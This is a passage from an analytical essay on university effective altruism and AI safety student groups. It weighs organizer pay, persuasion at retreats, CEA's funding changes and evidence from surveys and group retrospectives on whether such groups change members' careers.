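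Another commenter had worked on workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality, which deliberately used the same intensity to make people open to changing their minds. Many of the staff were convinced that existential risk was urgent, but the workshops taught only methods of thinking, and the commenter never heard anyone apply them to AI safety. It seems good for student retreats to follow the same rule and use an intense weekend to teach students how to compare problems rather than to tell them which problem is most important.

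### Paying organizers

Banerjee called the money he received for running Columbia's group outrageous. He doubted that it made much difference, because most of the organizers he knew came from wealthy families, and being paid had not made him take the role more seriously. Other student clubs rely on volunteers, and he was sure the campus newspaper would attack the group if it found out about the payments. He wanted funders to pay only students who needed the money, or to cut the rate to something like $15 an hour, and to stop paying organizers altogether if the funders' own survey of organizers found no benefit.

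He didn't say how much he was paid. According to the Anchorage Daily News story, Open Philanthropy's fellowship could pay an undergraduate leader as much as $80,000 a year. Health insurance could add another $14,500, and the leader's group could get up to $100,000 annually for its expenses.

McCurdy, by contrast, had worked several part-time jobs as a student, and a stipend let her spend that time on her group instead. She turned the money down in her last semester, when she no longer needed it. Organizers already had to request CEA's separate stipends, and CEA held back part of the money until the end of the semester to check that they had done the work. McCurdy sympathized with paying according to need but said that need was hard to assess.

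Jeyapragasan's grant replaced a teaching assistantship, so at Stanford the money did free up time. All three accounts suggest that pay makes a difference mainly when a student would otherwise have to take another job. That is a good argument for Banerjee's first proposal, though need is hard to judge. But it is still awkward to take career advice from a friendly student whose funder hopes you will choose certain careers.

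### Jeyapragasan's answer

When Rob Wiblin put Hawking's criticisms to Jeyapragasan a couple of weeks after they appeared, Jeyapragasan agreed with many of them. He said organizers should be honest about how much they know and how confident they are, and shouldn't tell a doubter to trust the people who have thought about it more. He thought this honesty was also more attractive to people who might contribute a lot, since people are good at sensing a sales pitch. For EA groups in particular, he wanted members to think rigorously about how to do the most good, and he didn't want organizers to choose a cause and say whatever would get people to work on it.

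He was less willing to give up persuasion altogether. He called it a sad fact that the truth of an argument is only part of what changes people's minds. They accept a conclusion more easily when acting on it doesn't require giving up too much and the next steps look exciting, so he thought it reasonable to present ideas in ways that engage people. He is right, and any good teacher does something similar. But exciting next steps, such as Banerjee's trip to San Francisco, also make false conclusions easier to accept. His defence works only if the group also gives people good reasons to doubt and enough time to consider them.

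Jeyapragasan admitted that he had tried to make Stanford EA a "factory of impact" and said he might still not have fully corrected this. His admission only partly answers the critics, because he regretted neglecting the members who were already most involved, while Hawking was worried about people who had not yet made up their minds. A group could follow Jeyapragasan's correction exactly, spend all its time on its keenest members, and have even less time for Alice.

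### What CEA changed

In its report on the summer of 2023, CEA (2023) said it had raised its bar for supporting organizers because there was less funding. Most of the applicants it rejected were turned down because they were not yet able or comfortable enough to discuss complicated EA ideas. The higher bar partly addresses Hawking's complaint that people who had known about EA for a few months were running groups.

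In late 2023 CEA also suspended guaranteed stipends for organizers of new groups. *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been up To?* (CEA Groups Team, 2024) explains the decision on the grounds that the money could do more good elsewhere, and does not mention the effect on newcomers' trust. CEA still paid for ordinary costs such as snacks and books. Between August 2023 and June 2024 it gave 52 groups about $122,000, or roughly $2,350 each.

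Retreats for organizers continued. The 37 people who attended one in January 2024 rated their likelihood of recommending it at 8.9 on average. Such a score is little help in judging Banerjee's worry, because he took months to decide that his own retreat had misled him.

CEA has also put more work into evaluation. The outcomes it listed in 2023 included interviews and full-time jobs at EA organizations, career advice from 80,000 Hours, and pledges to give away a tenth of one's income. Bob might do any of these. To learn about Alice, a group would have to try something like Hawking's suggestion of offering pizza to people who quit the fellowship in return for hearing why they left.

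## Whether groups change careers, and whether AI safety groups do it better

Hardly anyone has interviewed the people who leave student groups, but in 2023 the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, surveyed 329 people who had stayed in the field or were close to entering it. The respondents included staff at AI companies and at organizations working on AI risk, as well as promising people early in their careers. Open Philanthropy asked them to name the four influences that had mattered most to their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. Asya Bergal, who funds this kind of recruitment at Coefficient Giving, published the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026).

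People named university groups most often, with 82 people, or 25 percent, doing so. 80,000 Hours was named by 66, EA conferences by 38 and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing by 37. Only six people named SERI MATS, but it was still young, while student groups had been recruiting for years, so the gap doesn't mean that groups do more for each person they reach.

The sample was far from random. Open Philanthropy found some respondents through organizations that do this kind of recruiting, and those people were more likely than others to credit such organizations. Respondents also knew that Open Philanthropy was asking, which may have brought programmes it funded to mind. Bergal acknowledges both problems and adds that the answers mostly describe influences from 2020 to 2022.

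The survey also provides no way to work out what share of group members change careers. The 82 people could be one in 20 of the students who joined a group, or one in 500. Someone who quit after a bad introductory talk and went into banking would not have received the questionnaire.

Naming an influence also doesn't mean that the career depended on it. Bergal collected some longer accounts, which vary a lot on this point and which she says are partly cherry-picked. Adam Kaufman, who works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thought Harvard's AI safety group had probably made a real difference to him. Ryan Kidd ranked his university EA group in Queensland above everything else, including MATS. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, guessed that knowing people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety had sped things up by about six months. All three might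 put a group in their top four influences. But the multiplier argument depends on organizers adding whole careers, and six months is one-eightieth of a 40-year career.

On a panel later published as *Community building in effective altruism (panel discussion)* (2024), Jeyapragasan gave the example of Lennart Heim, whose summer project at SERI, he said, had largely started work on compute governance, the attempt to govern AI through the chips it runs on. If he is right, one fellow may account for much of what that summer's programme achieved, and the average fellow's results would be a poor measure of its impact.

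I expect most of the groups in the survey were EA groups, though the published table doesn't separate them from AI safety groups.

Bergal writes that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, whereas now they more often encounter it directly. The best evidence that groups lead people into AI safety careers therefore comes largely from groups that were recruiting for something broader.

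### Five times as many applicants at MIT

By mid-2023 Jeyapragasan had spent a year helping to run MIT's AI safety group and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which supports AI safety students around Harvard and MIT. In *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023) he argued that someone who could run either an AI safety group or an effective altruism group well would usually do more good running the AI safety group. He assumed that reducing existential risk from AI is probably the best way to do good, so organizers who doubt that have less reason to accept his conclusion.

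His main evidence was that MIT's AI safety programmes had received about five times as many applications as its EA programmes, after similar amounts of outreach. The gap was wider among applicants with relevant skills. About two dozen students with research experience or top results in international science and mathematics competitions joined the AI safety programmes, while very few such students joined the EA ones. He thought the pattern was similar at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, with somewhat smaller gaps.

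Graduate students and professors also responded better, since they could discuss a technical subject they knew something about. Organizers had to learn the subject too, which made it easier for them to move into research later. And students didn't have to accept a moral philosophy first. Jeyapragasan believed many people working full-time on AI risk, perhaps most, were not mainly motivated by impartial concern for future generations.

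The applications are good evidence about what attracts MIT students, but many of those students didn't stay. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, the two groups' own account of their first big term, lists poor retention at MIT among the groups' mistakes, perhaps because the programmes began too late in the semester. If 15 percent of 20 EA applicants and 3 percent of 100 AI safety applicants stayed, each cause would gain three committed members. Several organizers also spent most of their working time on the Harvard and MIT groups, so a volunteer elsewhere shouldn't expect the same numbers.

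Jeyapragasan had his own doubts about AI safety groups. They were too new for anyone to know whether early enthusiasm would last, and strong ethical commitments might matter more for a lasting career change than he thought. The ones he knew had put less emphasis on careful reasoning than EA groups did, and adding it felt slightly unnatural. AI risk was also becoming much less neglected, so students might soon hear about it without a club's help.

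He also worried that groups might speed up AI by training people who then went to work on making it more capable. He guessed that, with so much excitement about AI already, a group could do good on balance even if it produced more than ten such people for every safety researcher. Nobody in the thread had data. One commenter put the actual figure at about one for every 20 safety researchers, but didn't trust the number. Another thought this was too optimistic, and knew people who had gone into capabilities work because they couldn't or wouldn't find safety jobs.

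### The case for keeping EA groups

Jessica McCurdy of CEA wrote a companion piece, *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS* (2023). She described herself as fairly confused about the choice and focused on reasons against starting an AI safety group, because Jeyapragasan had covered the reasons for starting one. The successful AI safety groups were about a year old, at top universities, with very talented organizers and a lot of money. EA groups had lasted longer and in more places.

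She also thought that many good EA organizers would make mediocre AI safety organizers, since they would need to know the subject well and enjoy it. Her ideas for getting more theorists, senior researchers and project managers into the field were things like talent searches and recruiting from PhD programmes. A social club for undergraduates wasn't an obvious way to get any of these people. She suggested that the choice might depend on how good an organizer would be at running a research programme.

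Gledhill (2023), in *Why EA Community building*, agreed that talking about AI safety is the most direct way to get people to work on it. But some talented students come because they want to know how to do the most good, and an AI safety group might never attract them. He cited a 2020 survey in which 42 percent of respondents mentioned a local group. If the risks from AI differ from what people expect, a network of people who care about doing the most good will still be useful.

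Jeyapragasan soon moved some way towards this view, saying on the panel later in 2023 that he had come to see more value in EA groups since writing his post. Many of the people most involved in the AI safety group had already been in EA or joined it afterwards, and he thought EA was unusually good at getting people to act on their beliefs. This makes the MIT comparison less one-sided. If the AI safety group drew some of its most committed members from EA, closing a university's EA group to concentrate on AI safety could leave the AI safety group without such members.

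### What the newer groups found

EA groups and AI safety groups now get their funding separately. Open Philanthropy had already passed its EA group funding to CEA, and in July 2025 it handed most of its funding for AI safety groups to Kairos, a non-profit that trains people for the field. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) offers organizers $500 to start with, more money once they have a budget, and regular calls with someone experienced. Some graduate students can also get a stipend, but the announcement doesn't offer one to undergraduates, so they probably wouldn't have the paid time Jeyapragasan had.

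The most direct test of whether a course changes career plans comes from the University of British Columbia. Lucy and Josh describe their group's first year, 2024 to 2025, in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*. They had hoped to get one to three students excited about AI safety, and about 50 took part in their programmes. Josh started the group partly because of the multiplier argument. He thought students give their careers so little thought that hearing strong arguments about AI risk might redirect many of them.

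At the first and last sessions of the technical course, participants anonymously rated how far they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average rose from 3.41 among 22 people to 3.69 among 16, and the median stayed at 3.5. The average may have risen because people with lower ratings missed the second survey, not because anyone changed their mind. If the six missing people had averaged about 2.7 at the start, the other 16 would already have averaged 3.69. The organizers could have checked this by giving each person a code and comparing their two answers.

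Josh concluded that the course had at most a modest effect, and he didn't notice people changing their plans. But about seven former participants now work in AI safety, and he guesses that the group helped cause at least some of those decisions. The course may have mattered a great deal to two or three people while barely changing the average, or those people may have already decided on AI safety before they joined.

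Georgia Tech's group has published more about what happens after the course. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* (2025) estimates that over 90 percent of the group's organizers and engaged members had taken the introductory fellowship, but that under 20 percent of fellows became engaged members. Suppose 100 students take the fellowship and 18 become engaged members, while two other people become engaged without taking it. Then 90 percent of engaged members are former fellows, even though 82 of the 100 fellows didn't become engaged.

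The following year went much better. Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that more than 15 members obtained paid fellowships or full-time roles, including places at MATS and at METR, which evaluates AI systems. They call it an outlier year. The group accepted about 169 people into its fellowships, but 15 out of 169 isn't a success rate, because some of the members who found places had joined earlier.

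The organizers also observed that almost everyone who had completed a competitive fellowship, or was likely to stay in the field, had shown an interest in AI safety early on. Dave Banerjee had said something similar about Columbia. This suggests that the fellowship mainly finds people already inclined to do this work. That can still be valuable, because an interested student may not know which programmes exist or may doubt they could get into one. But it has a smaller effect than persuading someone who would otherwise have become a banker.

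### Selection, research and follow-up

The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative advises concentrating on a few exceptional people, which is close to the view Jeyapragasan reached, but such people are hard to identify. The group accepted about 58 of 150 applicants to its technical course in the autumn and later realized that it had missed several excellent ones. Its organizers concluded that selection was noisy and recommended running more fellowships when there are enough promising applicants. They choose whom to focus on after meeting people, which seems safer than relying on an application form.

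Like Jeyapragasan, they consider one-to-one conversations the most neglected tool. One of their best recruits became an organizer after a dinner and is now METR's chief of staff. They prefer larger discussion groups than he did, with five or six in the room, and suggest starting technical groups with 10 to 12 because about half drop out. Neither he nor they have compared group sizes directly. Starting with 12 saves organizers' time, but smaller groups might have a lower dropout rate.

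The hardest part is still deciding what to offer people after the course. Georgia Tech's organizers formed teams of fellows and supervised them on six research projects, and expect two of the projects to produce something publishable. They also asked fellows to propose follow-ups to existing projects, but nobody completed one independently. At British Columbia, nobody did the optional projects that the organizers offered over a reading break, and only two people came to a short hackathon in the week before finals. The organizers there think they should have made a project part of the course from the start.

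Georgia Tech also ran technical study groups with help available on request. In 2025, a few months in, it reported that most of the eight people who had joined planned to work in AI safety full-time. A year later only two of about 40 participants were still involved, and the group closed the programme. Some of the others may be working on AI safety elsewhere, but plans made early in a course are a poor guide to what people will do.

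An organizer from the University of Chicago, commenting on the 2025 post, thought groups should give beginners their first research experience, with experienced students managing the projects. This might save a student about a year, although getting from there to a good research organization would still take three years or more. Georgia Tech's organizers replied that over 95 percent of the new undergraduates who wanted to do research with them had already seen some technical research. They would rather help people publish their first work on AI safety. Both could be right about their own students, because a club adds little by offering a first research experience at a university where first-year students can easily join a laboratory.

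Jeyapragasan's advice to tell people about the next step still looks sound. But a student who wants a research job needs a mentor and several months of work, which most clubs can't supply. Referring students to outside programmes solves this only for those who get in.

### Starting more groups

According to Kairos's profile, its Pathfinder Fellowship supported 65 organizers at 51 universities in autumn 2025. By 2026 it supported over 100 organizers a semester, and Coefficient Giving had given Kairos $50 million for two years. Kairos says it has identified about 80 participants in its programmes who now have full-time roles at core AI safety organizations. It believes a large fraction of them got there mainly because of its work. It believes this partly because many had dealt with no other AI safety programme.

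The 80 people came from across Kairos's programmes, including SPAR, a remote research programme that had 309 participants in a single round, so the figure can't be credited to student groups. The fact that someone dealt only with Kairos is also weak evidence that Kairos made the difference, because a person who found SPAR might have found another programme if SPAR hadn't existed. It would be better to compare participants with applicants who just missed a place. If nearly as many of those applicants reached the same jobs, Kairos made less difference than it thinks.

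Kairos now estimates that its most promising participants start doing useful work within five to nine months, down from an earlier estimate of one to three years. This is compatible with what the Chicago organizer said about beginners. The shorter estimate weakens the argument that AI is advancing too fast for student groups to be worth running, at least for the strongest students.

Interest is growing without much help from clubs, as Jeyapragasan expected. SPAR's applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and many applicants cited recent AI news. On the 2023 panel, he suggested that if AI risk became a mainstream concern, resources should move from outreach towards helping people already concerned. The reports from Georgia Tech and British Columbia support this suggestion, since both groups found plenty of interested students but struggled to help them act on their interest.

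Some organizers still think there are too few groups. In *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, Chin and Rodskog (2026) count groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. With funding from Kairos, they look for potential founders online and through referrals, talk to them, and help the promising ones find co-organizers and apply to Pathfinder. They may also help run a new group during its first term.

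Chin and Rodskog's evidence that their new initiative will work includes the 2023 survey, which is a poor guide to what the next group will achieve because it mostly reflects older groups. The founders of those groups chose to start them unprompted, while the initiative has to persuade people to start one. But a student at a university without a group has fewer ways to hear about AI safety or meet anyone who works on it, so a modest group there could make more difference than a better one at MIT. Chin and Rodskog could test how much difference new groups make by choosing at random which of their 36 priority universities to approach first, then comparing how many students from each go on to work in the field.
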